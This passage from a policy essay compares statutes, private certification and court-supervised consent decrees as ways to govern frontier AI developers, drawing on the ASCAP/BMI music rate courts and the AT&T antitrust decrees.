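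Critics who prefer legislation also have to say what it would contain. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want a statute that applies to large AI developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. It would cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development.

Their main reason is that models change too quickly to serve as the trigger for regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If the threshold were based on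 dangerous behaviour instead, a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which doesn't usually happen to a drug after it leaves the factory. AI developers face similar risks that have little to do with any one model's properties. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage an internal safety system. Developers' duties could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between them.

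They anticipate that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold and reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. They admit they have a weaker answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies.

This partly supports using a decree, which also supervises a company as a whole and does not need a definition of "frontier model" to decide whom it covers. But unlike a decree, a statute would automatically cover a new company that crossed the spending threshold, and could regulate its security practices without a violation or the company's consent.

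One can support a statute without supporting a powerful agency. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

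Ball fears that groups besides AI companies would lobby a single regulator too. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and banks have reasons to slow AI down, and could press the regulator to require, for example, that a licensed professional review an AI's work. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips is short of money and uses outdated computer systems, even though both parties support the controls.

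Ball also has doubts about relying on courts. Most injury lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so they rarely establish the facts or set a precedent. Awards for similar injuries vary widely, and victims receive only about half of the money. The obvious risk in Ball's own plan is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. He includes safeguards against this, but a developer that dislikes all of the certifiers can still decline to join, an option that a company under a decree doesn't have.

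Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, puts much more trust in government. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. It also criticizes the federal government's improvised limits on model releases in June 2026 and calls for clear rules instead. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published that August, sets out a detailed plan for a federal law. The law would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the computing threshold regularly, which only partly answers the objection to such thresholds.

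Each developer would publish a safety plan that meets minimum federal standards and covers five kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government examiners would check the plan continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days. Unlike Ball, ARI would not protect companies from lawsuits in return for complying.

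In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Judges would have an important role, but they would be reviewing a decision officials had already made. The whole law would expire after nine years, close to the usual length of a federal antitrust decree. A decree normally ends on schedule, but Congress could vote to renew the law.

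A regulator created by statute looks better suited to preventing accidents than anything a court could build out of antitrust law. It would have full-time examiners, a clear legal basis for stopping a model and rules that apply to newcomers. Supporters of a decree are left to argue that Congress might never pass the statute, or might pass it and then underfund the regulator, as Ball would predict. A decree could at least make the company pay for its own monitor, and could end when an adequate statute takes effect. This is a reasonable case for a decree as a stopgap, but it does not show that a court would do the job better.

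### Where the disagreement is factual

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much it matters that elected officials make the rules. Much of it depends on facts, and evidence from past supervision could change a reasonable person's mind about them:

- Can a judge set fair terms? The Supreme Court expects judges to be bad at setting prices and conditions of access, while Noti-Victor and Tang think that the music courts have managed it. It would help to know whether court-set fees resemble those in comparable deals made without a court, and how long the disputes take. If judges do this badly, a decree that forces an AI developer to share its technology would be hard to run, and a break-up would look more attractive.
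- Can an order keep up with technology? Epstein thinks the AT&T decree was bound to fall behind. The useful measure is the delay between a change in the industry and a change in the order, compared with the delay before a legislature or agency responds. Courts could be slow and still be faster than Congress.
- Can an outsider find out what a technical company is doing? The plaintiffs in the advertising case expected Google to find new ways to favour itself. Supporters of conduct rules expect monitors and technical experts to catch this. Past cases can show whether they found problems themselves or waited for competitors to complain. The same evidence bears on ARI's examiners, who would face equally well-informed companies.
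- Who captures the supervisor? Ball worries about professions lobbying an agency, Epstein about competitors who benefit from a decree, and Sandler and Schoenbrod about lawyers and judges who don't want to let go. One can check who asked for changes to old decrees and who got them.
- Can a court prevent physical harm? Nearly all the business decrees in this debate concern prices, contracts and competitors. A court can correct a bad licence fee later, but it can't recall a dangerous model once strangers have copies of it. The relevant evidence comes from courts and agencies that have supervised dangerous industries, and in particular from whether they acted before an accident or only afterwards.

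## Can a court set fair terms? The music rate courts

Federal judges in New York have had the power to set ASCAP's licence fees since 1950 and BMI's since 1994. Few judges have had as much practice at setting commercial terms under a decree, so their record is probably the best evidence of how well judges do it. They have made music licensing workable. It is much harder to say whether their fees are correct, partly because economists doubt that a single correct fee exists.

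### From a radio boycott to two rate courts

Songwriters and publishers founded ASCAP in 1914 because they could not find and bill every theatre, dance hall and tavern that played their songs. ASCAP pooled their rights and sold blanket licences to its whole catalogue. This was convenient for everyone, but it meant that songwriters who might have competed on price sold through a single organisation. Radio stations objected most loudly. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association set up BMI as a rival, and BMI signed writers in genres that ASCAP had shut out, including country and early R&B. According to Noti-Victor and Tang, BMI's catalogue soon grew large enough for radio stations to boycott ASCAP for all of 1941.

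The Justice Department sued both ASCAP and BMI that year, alleging that ASCAP's blanket licence was an illegal pool of copyrights. It never had to prove this, because both organizations settled. The decrees allowed them only non-exclusive rights, so a songwriter could still license a song directly to a radio station. Broadcasters protested that BMI was the remedy for ASCAP's monopoly and did not deserve a decree. But BMI's decree also stopped broadcasters from using its catalogue to keep out newer kinds of distributor.

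In 1948 a federal judge wrote that almost every part of ASCAP's structure involved an antitrust violation. Two years later an amended decree gave every applicant an automatic licence and created a rate court, in which a judge would set the fee if the two sides could not agree. BMI had no rate court until 1994, when it asked for one. It wanted to keep receiving royalties during disputes and to face fewer of the antitrust suits that tended to follow failed negotiations. The Justice Department supported the change but warned that judges should not become a substitute for competition. Supervised companies rarely ask for more supervision, so BMI's request is decent evidence that a rate court can help the seller as well as the buyer.

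ASCAP's current decree, from 2001, forbids it to charge different rates to "similarly situated" customers, meaning businesses in the same industry that operate similarly and use music in similar ways and about as often. The decree also keeps the ban on exclusive rights, which ASCAP has broken. In 2016 ASCAP agreed to pay $1.75 million over about 150 exclusive contracts with songwriters and publishers, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim against ASCAP*. Those contracts mattered because a direct deal with the songwriter or publisher is the main alternative to a blanket licence.

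### How a rate case works

A new streaming service that wants ASCAP's catalogue sends a written request and may play the music from that date. If the two sides have not agreed on a fee within 60 days, the service can ask the court to set one. BMI's procedure gives it up to 90 days to name a fee it considers reasonable, and either side can go to court if negotiations fail.

While the case continues, the judge can order the customer to pay an interim fee, which the final ruling may retroactively raise or lower. Setting an interim fee can involve a lot of guesswork. YouTube offered ASCAP $79,500 for the period from its 2005 launch to the end of 2008, while ASCAP wanted $12 million. In 2009 the judge set an interim fee of $1.61 million for the period through March 2009, and $70,000 a month after that.

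At trial, the performing rights organization has to prove that its proposed fee is reasonable. If it fails, the judge works out a reasonable fee from all the evidence. The legal test is what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree to at arm's length. In a dispute over concert licences, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2023) said the fee should give songwriters the value of their copyrights, but no payment for what the performers contribute and no premium for BMI's market power. The fee directly applies only to the customer in the case, but the ban on discrimination lets similar customers demand the same terms.

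The automatic licence removes the organization's strongest threat, withholding the music, but it can also remove the customer's reason to settle quickly. The Second Circuit's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (2026) describes an extreme example, the concert dispute. BMI ended its licence with the promoters at the end of 2013, and they went on paying roughly the old rates under an interim agreement. BMI petitioned the court in 2018. After a five-week trial, Judge Louis Stanton set much higher rates in March 2023, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews the rate courts, threw them out in February 2026. BMI then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in August the North American Concert Promoters Association (2026) waived its right to respond. By then the promoters had gone more than twelve years without a final rate.

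Stanton also refused to award BMI interest for the years before his judgment. The Second Circuit thought he was entitled to refuse, but told him to reconsider because his decision may have depended on the faulty rates. Without interest, a customer whose interim fee is too low in effect gets an interest-free loan, which grows as the case continues.

### Setting a price without a market

The willing-buyer test asks for a price from a competitive market, and no such market exists for blanket licences. The Second Circuit lists three difficulties:

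- There are no competitive prices to observe, because a few organizations control nearly all the rights.
- In a competitive market, the price should fall to the cost of serving one more customer. Letting one more bar play a song costs almost nothing, and may even save money because the organization no longer has to police that bar. The theoretical price is therefore zero or less, which would leave songwriters unpaid.
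- In the concert case the buyer was powerful too. Companies belonging to Live Nation and its rival AEG pay about 90% of the fees under the promoters' licence. When one large seller faces one large buyer, economic theory gives a range of possible prices and cannot pick one.

Judges therefore start with prices that similar parties have already agreed to, and adjust them for changes in the business and differences in the rights. This is sensible, but the resulting price depends heavily on which agreements the judge chooses for comparison, as the concert case shows.

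BMI's previous licence charged 0.3% of ticket revenue at smaller venues and 0.15% at those with more than 10,000 seats, for an overall average of 0.21%. For the years from 2018, BMI asked for 0.8%. Its expert, Catherine Tucker, compared this with sixteen other licences. She converted each into a single percentage of ticket revenue, then scaled it by how much concerts used each organization's music. For example, if concerts used twice as much of BMI's music as ASCAP's, she assumed a promoter should pay BMI twice as much. The results for the American licences are below, alongside BMI's earlier licence.

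| Licence | Is the seller under a decree? | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| BMI with the promoters' association (2006) | Yes | 0.21% |
| ASCAP with the promoters' association (2020–2021) | Yes | 0.27% |
| SESAC with the promoters' association (2019–2024) | No | 0.40% |
| BMI with other promoters (2017) | Yes | 0.42% |
| ASCAP with other promoters (2021) | Yes | 0.43% |
| SESAC with other promoters (2021) | No | 0.59% |
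| GMR with six individual promoters (2015–2018) | No | 0.63% |

The same association paid SESAC about one and a half times what it paid ASCAP for a comparable amount of music, and nearly twice what it had paid BMI. This is fairly good evidence that the decrees hold fees down. It doesn't show whether ASCAP and BMI charge too little or SESAC and GMR charge too much.

There is good reason to suspect the latter. Promoters usually don't know which songs an artist will perform, so they need a licence from all four organizations. Even an organization with a small catalogue can then charge a high price, because a single unlicensed song exposes the promoter to a copyright suit. Television and radio stations have sued SESAC or GMR for charging inflated prices on take-it-or-leave-it terms, which Noti-Victor and Tang regard as a sign that the unregulated market has worked no better. But allegations are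 weak evidence of overcharging, and promoters as large as Live Nation and AEG have considerable bargaining power. A songwriter could reasonably reply that GMR's rate is what strong buyers pay when the seller is free to refuse.

Stanton accepted the SESAC and GMR licences as comparisons because nobody had forced those organizations to sell. He rejected BMI's proposed rate of 0.8%, which only foreign licences supported, and set the rate at 0.5%. For a concert with $1 million in ticket sales, BMI's fee would rise from about $2,100 to $5,000. He also applied the percentage to more kinds of revenue, including VIP packages and the service fees that promoters receive (typically about 20% of a ticket's face value).

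The Second Circuit rejected both parts of the ruling. None of the earlier licences the parties put forward used the wider definition of revenue. That definition would have been costly to calculate and counted money that did not reflect what people paid to hear the music. The percentage relied too heavily on deals with individual promoters, although the association had always obtained lower rates from the same sellers. Stanton also had not identified any economic change that justified more than doubling the old fee. BMI (2026) disagreed with much of this, but was pleased that judges could still consider free-market rates.

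The ruling suggests that rate courts are better at continuing an existing bargain than at finding a new price. Relying on earlier deals is also circular, because ASCAP and BMI negotiated them when a rate court could set the fee if talks failed. If the first fees were too low, later judges may keep them too low while believing they are following the market. A judge pricing access to a frontier AI model would have only a short history of comparable deals to start from, and those deals might be no fairer than the early music ones.

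The definition of revenue sometimes matters more than the percentage. MobiTV delivered television and music channels to mobile phone customers. ASCAP wanted 2.5% of phone companies' retail revenue, adjusted for how much people used MobiTV and how much music they heard, which it calculated as $41 million for 2003 to 2011. MobiTV proposed $301,258 for 2003 to 2009. In 2010 Judge Denise Cote accepted MobiTV's method, which used the wholesale price of the programming. Her rate for all-audio channels was also 2.5%, but of a far smaller sum. She reasoned that songwriters should not receive a share of what customers paid for the phone network. The Second Circuit affirmed.

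### What sixteen cases can show

Noti-Victor and Tang examined twelve rate disputes involving ASCAP and four involving BMI. The judge set a fee at or near the customer's proposal in just under 40% of them, and roughly midway between the two sides' proposals in just under 30%. The judge clearly sided with the performing rights organization in only two. Redactions hid the outcome of two others, and one more had contradictory rulings, so the researchers counted it for neither side.

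These figures suggest that customers do better, but they can't support much more than that. With only sixteen rulings, a single case can shift the result by more than six percentage points. The list also mixes different kinds of ruling. Two decided whether the customer owed a fee at all, and two set only interim fees. The Second Circuit vacated the rates in three more, including the concert rate, which it vacated after the article came out. That leaves nine final rates that survived at least in part. The list also omits a 2015 ruling in which BMI got the rate it wanted from Pandora, the internet radio service.

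Even a complete list would not show whether judges favour customers. A side can "lose" by asking for too much, as ASCAP arguably did with MobiTV. The cases that reach judgment are also unusual, because the two sides could not settle them. Small bars and restaurants rarely have enough at stake to pay for an economist and a trial, so the sample is mostly broadcasters, technology companies and other large users of music.

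### Two judges and one streaming service

Pandora provides a better test, because two judges priced nearly the same license for the same company at about the same time. Publishers had planned to deal directly with streaming services, an arrangement known as partial withdrawal. Both judges rejected the plan in 2013, but with different results. Cote held that ASCAP still had to license the publishers' songs to Pandora. Stanton held that if a publisher barred BMI from licensing its songs to Pandora, BMI could not license them to anyone. Pandora therefore kept its access to the ASCAP songs but had to negotiate directly with publishers that left BMI.

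Cote ruled in 2014 on the fee Pandora should pay ASCAP. Pandora had offered 1.7% of its revenue for each year from 2011 to 2015. ASCAP wanted 1.85% for the first two years, 2.5% for the third and 3% for the last two. She set 1.85% for all five years. In her view, much of Pandora's success came from its own technology, so its growth did not entitle songwriters to a higher percentage. She also thought the service might help sell music elsewhere. The Second Circuit affirmed the rate in May 2015.

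That same month, Stanton set BMI's rate at 2.5% for 2013 to 2016. He gave great weight to Pandora's recent direct deals with large publishers. Cote had discounted earlier deals of this kind after finding signs that publishers and ASCAP had coordinated.

On $1 billion of revenue, Cote's rate gives ASCAP $18.5 million and Stanton's gives BMI $25 million, which is $6.5 million (35%) more. The size of the two catalogues does not explain the gap. In the concert case, Stanton later estimated ASCAP's share of the market at 46.5% and BMI's at 45.4%. If those shares were roughly right for Pandora too, all the songs on the service were worth about 4% of its revenue at Cote's rate and about 5.5% at Stanton's.

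The judges had defensible reasons for choosing different evidence, and the periods only partly overlapped. Still, they probably did not both find the one price a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on. A reasonable fee is better understood as a range, within which the judge picks a point.

Other cases show the same pattern. In 2010 Cote and Stanton both set fees for DMX, which supplies background music to shops. Cote set ASCAP's fee at $10.74 per location and Stanton set BMI's at $18.91, not counting separate minimum charges. Some of that difference may reflect how many songs DMX had licensed directly from each catalogue. The BMI rates for Music Choice, a cable and satellite music service, are harder to explain, because the same judge set both. Stanton first chose 1.75% of revenue, the top of the range Music Choice had proposed. After the Second Circuit vacated that rate, he chose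 3.75%, the bottom of BMI's range, and the Second Circuit vacated that rate too.

Until 2018, one judge heard every ASCAP rate case and another heard every BMI case. That year, the Music Modernization Act required the court to assign new cases at random among judges who do not oversee the decrees. Stanton heard the concert case because BMI had filed it shortly before the change. Random assignment makes it less likely that one judge's views will determine an organization's income for decades. But it also gives up expertise, which Noti-Victor and Tang count among the system's strengths. A new judge must learn the business from the two sides' lawyers and experts, and there is no reason to expect randomly assigned judges to agree more often than Cote and Stanton did.

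Putting ASCAP and BMI before the same judge might help more. Commercial radio stations recently had a dispute with both at once, and Complete Music Update (2025) noted that the two organizations might have had to argue publicly over their market shares. That argument could have tested whether their fees were consistent, but both settled before it took place.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the court

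The law professor Daniel Crane makes much the same argument about rate courts that Chayes made about decrees in general: both sides negotiate because a ruling is "an unappetizing risk". Because of the ban on discrimination, an organization that loses one case may have to offer the same rate to every similar customer. Crane found 52 antitrust cases in which a court had kept the power to set a reasonable royalty. He found signs that someone had asked a judge to use that power in only three of them, including the ASCAP and BMI cases.

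The lack of litigation under the other decrees suggests, encouragingly, that judges would not be overwhelmed by pricing disputes. But most of those decrees concerned patents, and it might be that nobody wanted the licences. Small music users that could not afford to sue alone often negotiate through trade associations.

The Radio Music License Committee (RMLC), which negotiates for commercial radio stations, has been unusually candid about such a bargain. Its licences with ASCAP and BMI expired at the end of 2021, and it settled with both in August 2025. ASCAP's terms are confidential. BMI's rate started at 2.14% of revenue for 2022 and reaches 2.20% for 2026 to 2029, according to Radio Ink's *BMI, ASCAP Secure Big Radio Rate Hikes With RMLC Settlements*, which puts the increase over the previous rate at more than 20%. RMLC (2025) told stations that it would have preferred a decrease but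 settled because ASCAP and BMI were relying on the rates that stations paid to other licensing organizations, and a judge who accepted that comparison might have imposed a "drastically higher" fee.

The radio settlement fits Crane's theory, but it also shows that the bargain depends on what the parties expect a judge to do. When the committee settled, Stanton's concert ruling, which had treated SESAC's and GMR's prices as valid comparisons, was still in force. The Second Circuit vacated it six months later. The stations may therefore have paid to avoid a risk that was smaller than it looked, although the appeals court did not forbid such comparisons. The prospect of a court-set rate also did not produce a quick deal, as the two sides took more than three and a half years to settle.

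### Two reviews and no changes

After failing in court, the publishers hoped that the Justice Department would rewrite the decrees to allow partial withdrawal, but in August 2016 the Department announced that no modifications were warranted. It also read the decrees as requiring "full-work" licences, an interpretation that BMI later overturned in court.

Suppose one writer of a song belongs to ASCAP, another to BMI and a third to GMR. With a full-work licence from BMI, a bar could play the song without paying anyone else. Under fractional licensing, BMI licenses only its own member's share, so the bar needs all three licences. The songwriters' organizations had treated fractional licensing as normal. *ASCAP, BMI Respond to Controversial Department of Justice Songwriter Rulings* (BroadwayWorld, 2016) reports their members' warning that a change to full-work licensing could seriously affect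 how people write songs and get paid. For instance, a writer might avoid working with someone from another organization to keep control over who licensed the song.

Because fractional licensing survived, music users may be unable to avoid an organization that holds a small share in each of many popular songs. The decrees limit only what ASCAP and BMI can charge for their shares.

The department opened another review in 2019. ASCAP (2019) called for changes to its "World War II–era" decree so that it could compete more fairly. Makan Delrahim, who headed the Antitrust Division, seemed sympathetic, having said publicly that the free market should be the default. The review lasted two years and drew more than 800 submissions, according to Delrahim's (2021) *Statement of the Department of Justice on the Closing of the Antitrust Division's Review*, but it left both decrees unchanged. In *U.S. Government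 Decree of Music Licensing Consent Decrees End with No Action*, NAB, the broadcasters' trade association, complained that the department had reopened the question "despite no discernable changes in the marketplace".

Noti-Victor and Tang infer that the decrees work better than the alternatives. A sceptical official left the decrees in place, which supports their view, and the 2016 review concluded that the system had served both creators and users well. But a stalemate could also explain why the decrees have survived, because buyers and sellers have built their businesses around the existing rules and any change would hurt someone with the legal resources to fight it.

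### Songwriters' objections and music users' replies

Members of Congress asked for another review in 2024, this time because businesses were complaining about the growing number of organizations that wanted payment. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) received more than 5,000 comments and summarized them without recommending a policy. Songwriters were the largest group of commenters, but over 4,600 of the comments were nearly identical letters from ASCAP members, and more than 6,800 BMI members signed a joint letter. The counts are therefore better evidence of organized campaigns than of independent opinion.

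Songwriters and publishers object that the government already regulates their work too heavily and that this lowers the value of their property. Unlike most sellers, ASCAP and BMI can't refuse a bad offer and must supply the music first and argue about the price later. ASCAP says costs are rising partly because customers now pay "true market value" for some rights, meaning those that SESAC and GMR sell outside the decrees. Some songwriters also welcome new organizations because these compete for members by offering better service and faster payment.

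Music users reply that this kind of competition doesn't help the buyer, because a radio station that needs every popular song has to buy licences from both ASCAP and GMR. Television broadcasters told the Copyright Office that when a fourth organization signed writers who had belonged to the other three, stations had to buy another licence and paid more in total for the same music. Hotels complained that the existing organizations do not lower their fees when writers leave. Brewers reported that some of their members had stopped offering music because of the fees and the threat of lawsuits.

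Judging by the adjusted concert rates, the users have the stronger argument on this point, though songwriters are right that a fee held down by a decree is not necessarily fair.

Two newer organizations, AllTrack and Pro Music Rights, have drawn particular complaints because businesses struggle to find out which songs they represent. ASCAP, BMI, SESAC and GMR have agreed to list their songs in a shared database, where a bar owner should at least be able to look up whom to pay.

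Even with better information, SESAC, GMR and the newcomers would remain outside the rate courts. The Copyright Office said in 2015 that treating the organizations so differently could encourage "regulatory arbitrage", and many music users now say it has. Some want Congress to register new organizations or set minimum standards for them. The Copyright Office still opposes new compulsory licences except where the market cannot work at all. For now, a judge can keep ASCAP's and BMI's fees within a reasonable range while a hotel's total music bill continues to rise.

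## Can a decree keep pace with technology? The AT&T record

AT&T, which once ran most of the American telephone system, came under one consent decree in 1956 and a second in 1982, and Congress ended the court's supervision in 1996. Over those forty years, telephone switches became computers, mobile phones went on sale and internet traffic began to cross the network. Some terms of the decrees were easy to apply despite these changes, while others required more than a decade of work by a judge, the Justice Department and many of the industry's lawyers.

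### What it takes to change a decree

The strict rule comes from the meatpackers' decree, after the companies asked for permission to sell groceries wholesale. A lower court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed it in *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932). Justice Cardozo wrote that a court always has the power to change an order that supervises future conduct, whether the order came from a settlement or a trial. But to release the meatpackers, he required "a clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions". The companies had to show that the reasons for the restriction had disappeared or that the hardship amounted to oppression. It wasn't enough to argue that they had made a bad bargain.

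The government can tighten an order more easily than a defendant can escape one. In 1953 a judge found that United Shoe had monopolised shoe machinery, but he imposed conduct rules rather than split it into three companies. He told both sides to report in 1965 on how the rules had worked. The government then asked for stronger measures, and the judge refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968) that the *Swift* test applies to a defendant who wants to escape an order, and does not protect a defendant from a stronger one. If an order has had a reasonable time to end a monopoly and has failed, the judge must try something else. The parties agreed on a supplemental judgment in February 1969.

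This difference would suit an AI decree, because a supervisor would probably want to add duties as models became more capable. But United Shoe had lost at trial, so the judge had a proven monopoly to end. A developer that settled without admitting liability could argue that there was no proven wrong to cure and that it had never agreed to the new duties. If the parties wrote a decree to prevent AI-assisted hacking, the government would probably need the developer's consent or a new lawsuit to extend it to biological weapons.

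The U.S. Supreme Court made it easier to loosen a decree in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a case about a Boston jail whose sheriff wanted to put two inmates in cells meant for one. The justices said that the "grievous wrong" standard was never meant to block nearly every change. A party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have shifted significantly, for example because compliance has become much more onerous or because unforeseen obstacles have made the decree unworkable. It must then show that its proposal fits the new circumstances, and the judge should change the decree only as much as those circumstances require.

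*Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) reported that lower courts disagreed about how far *Rufo* extended beyond jails, schools and other public institutions. The federal appeals court in Washington applied *Rufo* to AT&T. By then, though, most of the important disputes about AT&T depended on a different test, which the parties had written into the second decree.

### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department first sued AT&T in January 1949. It wanted to separate the company's telephone service from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment, because a telephone company that buys from itself leaves other manufacturers with few customers. The parties settled seven years later, and AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones, and confine itself largely to regulated communications.

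Once anyone could use the patents, a judge had very little left to supervise. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much other inventors built on them, using citations in later patents as a sign that someone had done so. It matches Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies, which the decree did not affect, and compares citations to each group before and after 1956. If citations to both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra citations to Bell's patents are the effect of the decree.

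An earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), estimated that follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications, the market that had prompted the lawsuit. This was probably because Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone switch would have had almost nobody to sell it to.

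The matched comparison makes this fairly strong evidence that the decree had an effect, but it is easy to read too much into the 17%, because citations are a rough proxy for inventions and inventions vary enormously in value. The effect of free patents is also hard to separate from that of the decree's other main term, which confined AT&T to communications. A small electronics company could build on a Bell patent without worrying that Bell would enter its market, and some of the extra innovation may have come from that assurance. A similar order might do much less in AI, where a developer's lead depends more on trained models, data and unpublished methods than on patents.

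The limit on AT&T's business needed updating by the 1970s. The network depended on computers and customers wanted to send data over it, but the decree still kept AT&T out of unregulated fields such as data processing. The limit stayed in place until 1982, when the settlement of a new lawsuit removed it.

### The break-up and the waiver system

In that lawsuit, filed in November 1974, the government accused AT&T of using its local telephone companies to hold back competitors. A long-distance carrier such as MCI could not reach most customers without AT&T's local lines, so AT&T could refuse it a connection or provide a poor one. After eleven months of trial, the two sides proposed a settlement on January 8, 1982. Judge Harold Greene obtained changes before he approved the decree in August 1982, and he approved AT&T's reorganisation plan a year later. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22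 local companies. It kept long distance and manufacturing, and could now enter other businesses (Congressional Research Service, 1984).

The local companies, grouped under seven regional companies, were still monopolies. The decree barred them from selling long-distance service, providing information services, making equipment and entering most other businesses. It also required them to connect every long-distance carrier on terms "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. The restrictions were meant to stop the regional companies from doing what AT&T had done, and they had no end date.

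The decree's own test for lifting the business restrictions was easier to meet than *Swift*'s. A regional company could enter a new market if it showed "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition there. When no party to the decree objected, the test was easier still, and the judge was supposed to approve a change unless it was certain to reduce competition. But AT&T was a party, and in 1992 the appeals court held that its objection alone was enough to bring back the "no substantial possibility" test, even if the Justice Department supported the request. AT&T could therefore make it harder for potential competitors to enter its own market just by objecting.

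Greene's procedure required a regional company to take its request to the Justice Department before going to court. The department collected comments from competitors and customers, investigated the likely effect on competition and gave the judge its view. From 1986, a company could also ask for a waiver that another regional company had already received, if the request raised no new issues.

In November 1983, before the break-up began, Greene was already ruling on requests to let mobile radio systems cross the boundaries that the decree drew between local and long-distance calls. He eventually granted more than fifty waivers to adjust those boundaries for mobile phones alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response of the United States in Opposition to Petition for a Writ* (1996) reports that the department completed 46 reviews in 1988 and 40 in 1995, but fewer than 40 in 1992, 1993 and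 1994 combined. Silberman (1990) called the appeal he was deciding "yet another in a stream of disputes" arising from the decree.

Some of these disputes arose because new services did not fit old definitions. One regional company wanted to run a "gateway" connecting a customer in one calling area to a computer in another. In 1990 the appeals court agreed with Greene that this was long-distance service and needed a waiver. The ruling followed the decree's wording, but it required an early online service to go through a procedure designed for telephone calls.

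Greene also made some larger changes. The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the business restrictions were still necessary. After the first report, in 1987, Greene let the regional companies enter businesses outside telecommunications. The following March he let them carry electronic mail, voice messages and pay-per-view television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*. They still could not produce the information they carried. He lifted that ban in July 1991 on an unopposed motion, after the appeals court told him to use the easier test for such motions.

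The U.S. Department of Justice's three-yearly reports lapsed. Greene had ruled in 1989 that the department could decide whether and when to file another. In 1995 BellSouth, one of the regional companies, argued that the missing reports and the lack of an end date had made the decree unworkable. *Response of the United States to Motion of Bellsouth Corp. to Remove* (1995) answered that neither was a change in circumstances, since the decree had never had an end date and Greene had left the reports to the department's discretion. That was probably right as law, but it also meant that the department could skip the only regular check on whether the decree was out of date.

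### One request from filing to decision

The regional companies also wanted to sell long-distance service to their mobile customers. A mobile call goes from the phone to the nearest tower and then to the mobile company's central switch. A long-distance call then has to travel from that switch to the network of the customer's chosen long-distance carrier. Local telephone companies, usually the regional companies themselves, owned the lines for this last step almost everywhere. The regional companies conceded that at least 90% of long-distance mobile calls used such lines. If they also sold long distance, they would have the means and a motive to give AT&T and MCI worse connections than they gave themselves.

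Greene had rejected a similar request in 1987. This time the companies went first to the Justice Department, which investigated and agreed to support the change if they accepted certain safeguards. They left some of these safeguards out of the motion they filed with the court in June 1994. In July, the department asked Greene to grant the motion with the safeguards restored. AT&T and MCI urged him to deny it because they thought the safeguards were inadequate.

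Greene then waited for Congress, which seemed about to pass a telecommunications bill. When the bill failed, he held a hearing. He decided the motion on April 28, 1995, ten months after the companies had filed it and longer still after they had first approached the department. Greene (1995), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, granted it on several conditions. A regional company had to:

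- run its mobile business through a subsidiary separate from its local telephone company
- resell other carriers' long-distance service, buying no more than 45% of it from any one carrier
- price local and long-distance service separately and sell them through separate sales forces
- give the department a plan for treating competing carriers equally, which the department had 90 days to review

The 45% limit shows how detailed this kind of supervision can become. It forced each company to use at least three suppliers, so that any company secretly favouring one would have more people to keep quiet. Greene refused to add a general order against discrimination because, he wrote, the companies already had a duty not to discriminate and another order would give him one more thing to enforce.

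He also added a condition nobody had requested. A regional company could sell mobile long distance only where the law allowed other firms to carry calls from the mobile switch to the long-distance carriers, and where at least one such firm already did. He accepted that these firms were small and expensive, but he thought long-distance carriers that feared discrimination would start using them and help them grow.

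The condition made the approval close to a refusal. By September 1995, five regional companies had submitted eight plans, and the department had reviewed four and approved one. The approved plan, from Bell Atlantic, covered Connecticut and western Massachusetts, where a telephone company outside the seven regional groups owned local lines. Bell Atlantic had submitted it on May 31 and received approval on August 29, 90 days later.

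The U.S. Department of Justice had supported the waiver but appealed against the extra condition. It argued in its brief that Greene had given long-distance carriers a way to block new competition. As long as AT&T and MCI kept sending calls over a regional company's lines, no alternative firm would be carrying them, and the regional company could not enter their market. This seems a better account of the incentives than Greene's, because a carrier could keep out a powerful competitor by doing nothing. The department also complained that he had imposed the condition without inviting comment. Someone would probably have pointed out the problem if he had asked.

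### Congress takes over

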